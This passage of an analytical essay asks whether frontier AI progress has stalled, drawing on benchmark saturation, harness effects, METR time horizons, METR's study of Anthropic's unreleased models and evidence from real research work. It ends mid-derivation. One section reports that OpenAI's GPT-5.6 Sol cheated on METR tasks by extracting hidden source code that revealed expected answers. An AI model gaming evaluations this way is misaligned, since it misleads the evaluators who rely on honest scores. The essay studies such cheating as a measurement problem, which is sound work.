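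Results broken down by difficulty are often more informative than the total score. In an invented test of 100 questions, 30 are faulty and never marked correct, models always solve 60, and ten are of medium difficulty. If success on those ten rises from 50% to 80%, the total rises only from 65% to 68%, so the chart looks flat despite a substantial improvement. If progress had really stalled, success on the ten would stay near 50%.

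This middle group can be small. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's estimated limit. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A low budget can also hold scores down. Existing software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a human weeks, according to The Decoder's article on MirrorCode. MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, requires a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. A single run of one large task took 19 days and cost $2,600. If a flat score starts rising again when testers allow more time and money, the cap was at least partly holding it down. The new score still isn't comparable with older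 scores from runs on a tenth of the budget.

METR has also proposed a measure that has no maximum score and accounts for spending. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes this "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest among volunteers to train a small language model as fast as possible. Humans spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

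A curve like this can flatten misleadingly even without a maximum score. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so the easiest savings are probably gone. An agent of constant ability would find less to improve each year.

### Changing the harness

The harness can greatly affect a model's score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. In this test, a model has to work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best score was 0.5% in March 2026. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

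Going from 0.5% to 62.7% is a gain of 5.8 logits, and going from 62.7% to 99.9% is a gain of 6.4. By this rough calculation, changing the harness produced a larger gain than almost six months of better models, though logits exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%.

The test is saturated on one harness and has 37 points of room on the other. If the next model scored 80% on the standard harness, that would look like a clear advance on 62.7% but a serious decline from 99.9%. Testers should therefore hold the harness constant when they measure the rate of progress. If scores plateau, they should try a different harness to check whether the plateau is real, because a model may have abilities that a poor harness doesn't let it use.

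The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes recent progress largely to software around the models, such as code interpreters, verification and harnesses. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR tried the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex in place of its own harnesses and found no significant difference. That is evidence against a large harness effect on METR's chart, but it doesn't settle Marcus's wider point, since developers may have trained the models themselves to use such tools well.

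### Tests with many steps

The way testers score long tasks can also change the shape of a benchmark curve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests models on a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. It measures only how many steps a model completes and how many runs it finishes, and these two numbers can show quite different trends.

Suppose a model has the same chance of failing at each step, each new generation halves that chance, and a single failure ends the run.

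| Chance of failing at each step | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |
| 0.625% | 28.9 | 82% |

Each model improves on the last by the same factor, but the gain in average steps shrinks each time, from 6.6 to 6.4, 4.5 and 2.7. The share of finished runs rises by 16 points, then 25, and only then by smaller amounts. Progress can therefore appear to be slowing if you plot average steps, or accelerating if you plot only the first three finishing rates.

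In a real network some steps are much harder than others. If every model gets stuck at step 20, both numbers will stay flat even if the models have improved at everything else. Once a model finishes every run, neither number can rise further. A reader should therefore check the results at each step and where the runs end.

OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, has a full score for completed tasks and a partial score that also gives credit for unfinished ones. If the partial score rises while the full score stays flat, models are still progressing because they are getting further into tasks, though a customer may be disappointed that they aren't completing more of them.

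### How a time horizon runs out of tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum in percentage points, but the suite has a longest task. The curve that METR fits to a model's results gives its chance of success at a task as:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

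Claude Opus 4.5's original horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 0.58. The fitted curve gives the model a 96% chance of completing a one-minute task and about a 25% chance of completing a 30-hour one. The 30-hour figure is hard to check because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer.

In January 2026, METR tried to make more room in its test by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, mis-scored or easy to cheat on (METR, 2026). In a February progress report, METR still described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). Since 8 May, its chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

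Scores on conventional tests flatten when the tests saturate, but time-horizon estimates become erratic, because once a model solves the longest tasks, nothing in the test limits the estimate from above. Lee gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

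In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry tested how far the estimates depend on such choices. In one experiment, he changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better record than its real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. A more reliable model can therefore get a shorter 50% horizon and look worse on a chart.

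Barry also removed the tasks that METR had made public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the removed tasks included a handful of optimisation tasks at which it did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. With all tasks included, Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. If GPT-5.2 changed as little as most models did, Opus 4.6's lead on the private tasks was only about 20%. A few tasks can therefore account for much of an apparent leap, and could do the same for an apparent stall.

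Cheating makes matters worse. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
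| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest figure would suggest a stall after Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and the highest would suggest an enormous leap. METR considers none of them robust. It judged that OpenAI's model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That judgement is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the trend continued, because it partly assumes that it did.

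The longer tasks METR needs are expensive. Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find experienced programmers willing to give up a month. METR's *Notes* up to 16 November 2026 announce no new task suite, though they include work on other measures of agents' ability. MirrorCode covers some of the missing range. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, a job it thinks would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

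MirrorCode also has room left, since its best reported score was 56% and every model failed the most complex tasks. The target programs are public, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others despite signs that they had memorised them.

### Half the time, or four times in five

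Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard, since the main weakness of current AI is unreliability. He adds that METR's suite still has plenty of room to measure progress at an 80% success rate, and more at 95%.

He has a point about the 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's was only a little over an hour, so the suite had many tasks shorter and longer than that. This makes the 80% horizon better than the 50% horizon for detecting a slowdown among the strongest models. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, which is evidence against the idea that the 50% bar alone produced the growth.

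However, the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, described the measure's limitations in a January 2026 note for METR. Because one curve with two parameters has to fit all the tasks, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This may partly explain Claude Opus 4.5's unremarkable 80% horizon, which is therefore weak evidence that reliability had stalled. Barry found that other reasonable curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100% while lowering their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

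The effective ceiling returns at still higher reliability thresholds. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the others but hasn't measured it. The chart therefore can't resolve Marcus's doubt about very reliable performance, because it can't show whether progress there is fast, slow or absent.

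Kwa also warns against reading much into small gaps between models. He writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it.

### The people behind the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the other axis of the calculation, the time tasks take humans. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. For the part of the original suite that covers tasks of a minute to 30 hours, it used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. It also paid people by the hour, which Witkin says rewarded them for working slowly. However, METR also offered bonuses for success and speed, and the speed bonuses gave people a reason to work faster.

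These are fair criticisms of the claim that a model has, say, a five-hour horizon, but they matter less for the rate of progress. If METR's engineers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be double what it should be, and the doubling time would be unchanged. Kwa similarly argues that because the tasks in the original suite differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much.

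His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that the same errors could matter a lot over a short period. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, only estimates. Suppose the recorded horizon goes from two hours to 16 in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the tasks labelled 16 hours really take eight, the horizon doubled only twice, or once every six months.

Barry thinks the estimated lengths of most of the longest tasks are probably too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. His rough correction lowers the frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Such errors would make recent progress look faster than it was. They are a fair objection to claims of acceleration since 2024, but they don't show that progress slowed.

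Witkin adds that models may have memorised the solutions to some tasks. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the original suite, eleven had solutions online. Barry estimates that about 15% of the current suite is public. His comparison with private tasks suggests that memorisation had little effect on most models' 50% horizons.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves other people or other AI agents, and few penalize a single mistake. METR's researchers had rated their tasks for "messiness", and no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result.

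Even that half was fairly tidy. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 on METR's 16-point messiness scale and none scored above eight, while writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis had made a broader objection in 2025. *The latest AI scaling graph* argues that one could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks on which GPT-4 succeeds half the time, even though people take an average of 30 seconds on one set and 20 minutes on the other.

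METR largely accepts this. Kwa writes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR argues that growth is similar even where the levels differ. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use and reports similar exponential trends. But much of that data was less robust than the software data, and the study predates the faster growth of the past year. METR also warns that the index behind its November finding about Anthropic may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, as Infobae notes.

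Data on real work are starting to appear. OpenAI tracks how often its agents complete research tasks inside the company. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in the autumn for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are gains of about 1.0 and 1.3 logits.

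The critics seem to be right about the level of performance. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February, while months later OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in real research. But the agents' success rates were rising quickly and are well below any plausible ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with a general stall. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

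Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He writes that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This version of the realism objection matters most here because a growing gap would mean that benchmarks can stay on trend while progress on real work slows. The evidence covers four months at one company, with a changing mix of tasks. It also compares growth with forecasts, but a slowdown would mean growth had fallen below its own earlier rate.

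### What a real stall would look like

The strongest benchmark evidence of a slowdown is a stall on several tests at once, provided that scores are well below the tests' effective ceilings. Three independent tests stuck at 45%, 55% and 60% through two rounds of flagship models would qualify if experts had checked the questions and put each ceiling above 90%. Success on the medium-difficulty questions would also have to be flat, and larger budgets and better harnesses would have to make little difference. The evidence would be stronger if the tests came from different organisations, which are less likely to share a scoring mistake.

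## Comparing developers' internal results with public evaluations

Critics of AI companies often complain that a model looks better inside the company than outside it. The complaint can refer to three different gaps:

| Gap | What it compares | What a widening would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Retest gap | A developer's score and an outsider's score for the same model | Developers are testing under kinder conditions or reporting more selectively |
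| Hidden-model gap | The best unreleased model and the best released one | The public frontier is falling further behind the internal one |
| Real-work gap | Scores on public benchmarks and results on private tests or real work | Models are improving faster at the tests than at the work the tests stand for |

Only the hidden-model gap is direct evidence of how far companies have progressed in private. The other two affect how much to trust a benchmark trend.

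### The same model, tested twice

The scores developers publish are often close to those from independent retests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agentic benchmark in which a model works by typing commands into a computer, Anthropic gave GPT-6 Astra, a competitor's model, a score of 57.9%. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, gave it 60%.

A difference of two points could easily be chance. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and on 40 of them the model is as likely to fail as to succeed. Two runs with the same harness and budget would then differ by three or four points on average.

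Internal and public results sometimes differ widely. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December, so part of the difference in scores came from the model itself.

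In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena later ranked the version that anyone could download 32nd.

If a developer's own scores exceed outsiders' scores by a constant amount, the gap doesn't change the estimated rate of progress, because it raises every point on the developer's curve equally. Mixing the two kinds of score can distort the trend. If a chart uses outsiders' scores for older models and the developer's own score for the newest one, the newest model appears to jump ahead at launch and then drop back once outsiders test it. A chart that used OpenAI's figure for o3 in December and Epoch's in April would have shown mathematical ability falling by more than half in four months.

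Outside testers also depend on developers for information about the models they test. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions METR asked OpenAI. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Checks like this narrow the retest gap, but they provide no information about models the developer hasn't shared.

### METR's study of unreleased models

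METR's November 2026 study is the best public evidence on the gap between unreleased and public models, though it covers only Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

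Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant data in a few cases.

METR's main measurement, given earlier, is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

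The looser range makes sense because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 holds only if the index and the method are right. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR also varied its choices in the analysis.

All of these ranges stay above 1, so the study is much stronger evidence that Anthropic hasn't slowed down than that its pace has doubled. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and NDTV reports that some disagreement remained within the team at the end.

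### One jump or a steeper slope

The released models alone don't show whether Anthropic's rate of progress rose or stayed the same apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. This makes the unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October, useful evidence.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical document published with the model, offers some support for the jump. Anthropic fitted a line to its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out later but belongs to a smaller family of models, was only 1.0 point above the line, which Anthropic considered within the normal scatter.

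One commenter on Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of Mythos took this as a sign that the jump came from the model's size. On this view, a company gets a one-off gain when it starts training a larger class of model, and afterwards each class may go on improving at its old rate. The commenter added that the argument would be weaker if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos's output, because Mythos may then have kept the Opus line on trend.

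An example shows why later models are needed to decide between the two explanations. Suppose the old trend was 15 points a year. The table gives the points gained since October 2025 in two cases. In the first, there was a six-point jump in April 2026 and the rate stayed the same. In the second, there was no jump, but the rate rose to 29 points a year from October 2025.

| Date | Jump, old rate | No jump, faster rate | Difference |
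|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| April 2026 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| July 2026 | 17.3 | 21.8 | 4.5 |
| October 2026 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 8.0 |

The two histories are almost indistinguishable in April. After that, the gap between them grows by more than a point a month, so a strong model from October is far more useful for telling them apart than one from May. Models 2, 3 and 4 come from late enough to make this distinction, and their scores are too high for a jump followed by progress at the old rate.

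Adding them raised the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so they were mainly useful for ruling out one explanation.

METR's data don't rule out a mixture of a jump and a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart in several ways, including with public models only. The version dprkay finds plausible has a substantial jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's data contradict a jump alone, dprkay concedes, but fit this combination quite well.

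The choice affects forecasts. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a jump alone implies another 15 points over the next year, dprkay's mixture implies about 24, and METR's main estimate implies about 29.

The redrawn charts also allow a rough estimate of how far Anthropic's private models were ahead of its public ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than two public models with the same dates. At 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Model 4 scored well enough for dprkay to guess that it belongs to the larger Mythos class. On these figures, Anthropic's best private model was ahead of its public ones in the autumn of 2026, but the lead was probably modest for most of the period.

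Public evaluations from the same month point in the same direction but don't settle the matter. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's own tests of public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. An unchanged rate of progress would also produce rapid improvement, so this is evidence against a stall but little help in judging whether the rate has doubled.

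### Objections to METR's finding

The most obvious weakness of METR's report to Anthropic is that outsiders can't check it. The full report was about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the evidence behind them.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his post, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which he said would worsen the risks METR is worried about. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and pointed out that OpenAI and Google have published more about how well AI does their own research.

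McCandlish's argument is reasonable for the details of training methods, but benchmark scores for a dozen models, with dates, probably wouldn't help a competitor much. Others would need those scores to test the jump themselves.

METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The hidden evidence therefore does not necessarily strengthen the case, although thezvi reads the report as implying that it does. The public version is best treated as one chart plus the judgement of well-informed people with no payment at stake.

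Another objection is that the starting point may be wrong. A ratio of 1.9 can mean that recent growth was fast or that earlier growth was slow, and METR lists the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores misleading.

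The 1.4 figure is more relevant to the AI frontier as a whole, because the frontier is the best model from any company. It is still an acceleration, but a much smaller one.

The blogger nostalgebraist takes this objection further in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, by breaking Epoch's public index down by company. In this breakdown, OpenAI's models produced the frontier's acceleration in 2024, while Anthropic's kept improving at their earlier rate. Anthropic's rate then roughly doubled in late 2025, a change that is visible in released models alone.

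Each company sped up once, at different times, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which OpenAI got a year earlier.

This is a serious alternative, and it changes what the study implies about the industry, because a company that is catching up can progress twice as fast as before while the frontier continues at its old rate. But the explanation can be tested once the company takes the lead, as nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic has, since the company's progress is then the frontier's progress. If Anthropic keeps up its new pace, the ECI frontier should rise much faster than the 14 points a year it has averaged since September 2024. If the frontier keeps rising at 14 points a year, either Anthropic has slowed again or the two indices measure different things.

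The study also covers only well-specified tasks. METR warns that the AECI could therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae reports that the estimate might instead be too low if further automation of research speeds progress up again. Readers cannot use the AECI itself to check either possibility, because any bias in the index affects every score in it.

### What Anthropic's staff say about their own speed

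Staff surveys are the least reliable evidence. In February 2026, the median Anthropic researcher said Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, and the average for Mythos Preview was four times, according to Todd. By October, the reported figure had reached twelve times, as mentioned earlier. The Indian Express says this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

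Taken literally, those answers imply a sixfold rise in eight months. But the questions and respondents varied, and an individual's speed is a poor guide to the company's. If AI makes people 12 times faster at half the work of improving a model, and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) = 1.85 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate for the company.

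People also misjudge their own speed. Todd cites METR's trial in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. Controlled trials have since begun to underestimate AI's effect, because people withhold the tasks on which it helps most. In a February update, METR (2026) quotes a developer who admitted keeping jobs out of its follow-up study if AI could finish them in two hours but they would take 20 by hand. The developer didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR now considers this trial design unreliable.

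In May, well before the November study, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about Opus 4.6. METR criticised the report's reliance on a survey of 16 staff, objecting to the small sample, coarse questions and framing.

None of the 16 researchers surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job, but such a small sample is a problem in itself. Even if 17% of all the researchers at the company had thought so, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20.

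METR also criticized the report for looking for full automation and neglecting the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. The November study measured this kind of speedup. The May review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it provides no evidence on whether Anthropic was right about Mythos.

### Is it twofold or not?

Anthropic's published statements through 2026 sound more cautious than METR's. Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold in its safety planning, so small differences around a twofold speedup have received a lot of attention.

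The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

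METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

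The September finding and METR's November estimate can both be true. METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which is a speed-up of about 1.7 times and so less than a doubling. Anthropic's wording also requires the doubling to be sustained, and METR's data cover only one year.

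| Estimate | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | below 2 | AI's effect on research speed |
| The same report's private figures, as METR read them | 1.97 | One of Anthropic's main indicators |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 | Anthropic's own estimate |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 | AECI, without the newest unreleased models |
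| METR, November | 1.9 | AECI, including unreleased models |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | Several companies' models |
| dprkay | 1.63, plus a jump | METR's chart, redrawn |

The numbers measure slightly different things, so their average means little. They do agree on the direction, and none is anywhere near a slowdown.

Anthropic had mixed incentives when reporting these numbers. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But a figure above two would have been awkward because it could trigger commitments in the company's safety policy just as its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

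McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against that policy. Dated AECI scores for every model, released or not, would be the most useful content, because anyone could then fit a jump, a steeper slope or both to the data.

### Benchmarks and real work

Public benchmark scores can keep rising steadily even when models are improving more slowly at real work. Companies know which benchmarks reviewers will quote, and they can train their models on similar tasks, which raises scores faster than the underlying ability.

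A private test of the same skill is a good way to catch gains that are specific to a public test. Suppose successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a public test but 50%, 62% and 73% on a private one of equal difficulty. The public score rose by two logits and the private score by one, so about half of the apparent progress is specific to the public test. If the private scores were instead lower by a constant number of logits, that would only mean the private test was harder.

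Real work differs from both internal and public tests because somebody has to want the result. METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks in 2025. According to its progress report from that year, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A benchmark that used only the automated tests would have counted most of that work as finished.

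OpenAI has published the richest data on real work. In September 2026, it released monthly success rates from January to July for its agents on research tasks inside the company, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, interpreted the rates as flat over those seven months. That would be striking, since benchmark scores rose quickly in the same period.

In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method. It shows the gains described earlier, including a doubling of the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and the autumn. The earlier chart was flat, so either most of the improvement came after July or the new method changed how the earlier months look. Because the methods differ, the two charts shouldn't be joined.

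Naam now claims instead that the agents' 80% task length is growing, but far more slowly than forecast. He puts that length at about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Google's figure is about nine minutes, but Google has published data for only one period, so there is no trend yet. METR-style time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

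Part of that difference comes from whose working time is used. METR times programmers with general skills, while a company's researchers are experts in their own code and, by one estimate that Naam cites, can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference in speed would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. But the difference in speed would stay much the same from month to month, so it can't explain a growing gap.

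A rough calculation suggests that both Naam and his opponents could be right about the growth. METR's curve for time horizons needs only two points to fix it. Using OpenAI's two success rates for each date, and taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives the following:

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
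| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The agents got much better at long tasks, though they still usually fail them, and the length of task they can complete reliably hardly changed. If the later figures are from October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon would take a year and a half to double. Someone who cares about reliable work would call the slower pace close to a stall.

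The 80% figures come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to, so they could easily be wrong. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted his number and the table's figures are unadjusted. Still, METR's benchmark tasks show similar growth at 50% and 80% success. If OpenAI's full data confirm that the 50% and 80% figures have diverged in real research, the reliability gap on real work is widening, and benchmarks that count a 50% score as success would not show it.

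### What base-model perplexity can add

In November 2026, OpenAI also published the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through the later training that turns it into an assistant or an agent. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then:

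perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. A lower perplexity is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 1.

Perplexity is a useful check on benchmark curves because it doesn't depend on a harness or on answer keys, which can be faulty. It also measures progress in the first stage of training separately, where many sceptics expect returns to run out.

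Perplexity has a floor well above 1, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Suppose the floor is 4 and successive models score 6, 5 and 4.5. The improvements shrink from 1 to 0.5, yet each new model removes half of the avoidable error left by the one before. A flattening perplexity curve can therefore hide continued progress, as a saturated test can. Scores are comparable only if every model is tested on the same text, divided into the same pieces, and none was trained on it.

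Perplexity's larger limitation is that it leaves out everything a company does to the model after pretraining. Reinforcement learning produced much of the progress since 2024, and tools let a model look things up and run code instead of predicting the answer. If OpenAI's perplexity stopped improving while its agents completed ever longer tasks, the slowdown would be confined to pretraining. Customers would have good reason to say that progress had slowed if the agents' results stayed flat, even if perplexity kept falling.

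## Measuring the lag from finished model to release and use

People sometimes conclude that AI is slowing because nothing impressive has come out lately, or because few businesses use what has. Both arguments depend on delays, which can change even if research continues at the same pace. Three delays are easy to confuse:

| Delay | Starts with | Ends with | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
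| Release lag | End of training | General availability | The release date, but rarely the end of training |
| Open-weight lag | Release of a closed model | Release of an open-weight model that matches it | Both release dates, though a "match" depends on the test |
| Adoption lag | Release | Widespread use | The release date, while surveys give only rough estimates of use |

Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it.

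Only the release lag can hide frontier progress from the public, because the other two delays begin once a model is on sale. It is also the hardest to measure, and even the date when training ended can be unclear. OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that it had been testing and improving the model since then. The version released in March 2023 included some of that later work, so the public was slightly less than seven months behind.

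### How a changing lag distorts the trend

Let C(t) be the highest capability that any developer has reached by date t, and L(t) the release lag at that date. The best public model then has capability C(t − L(t)). Differentiating gives the rate of progress that the public observes:

visible rate = C′(t − L) × (1 − L′)
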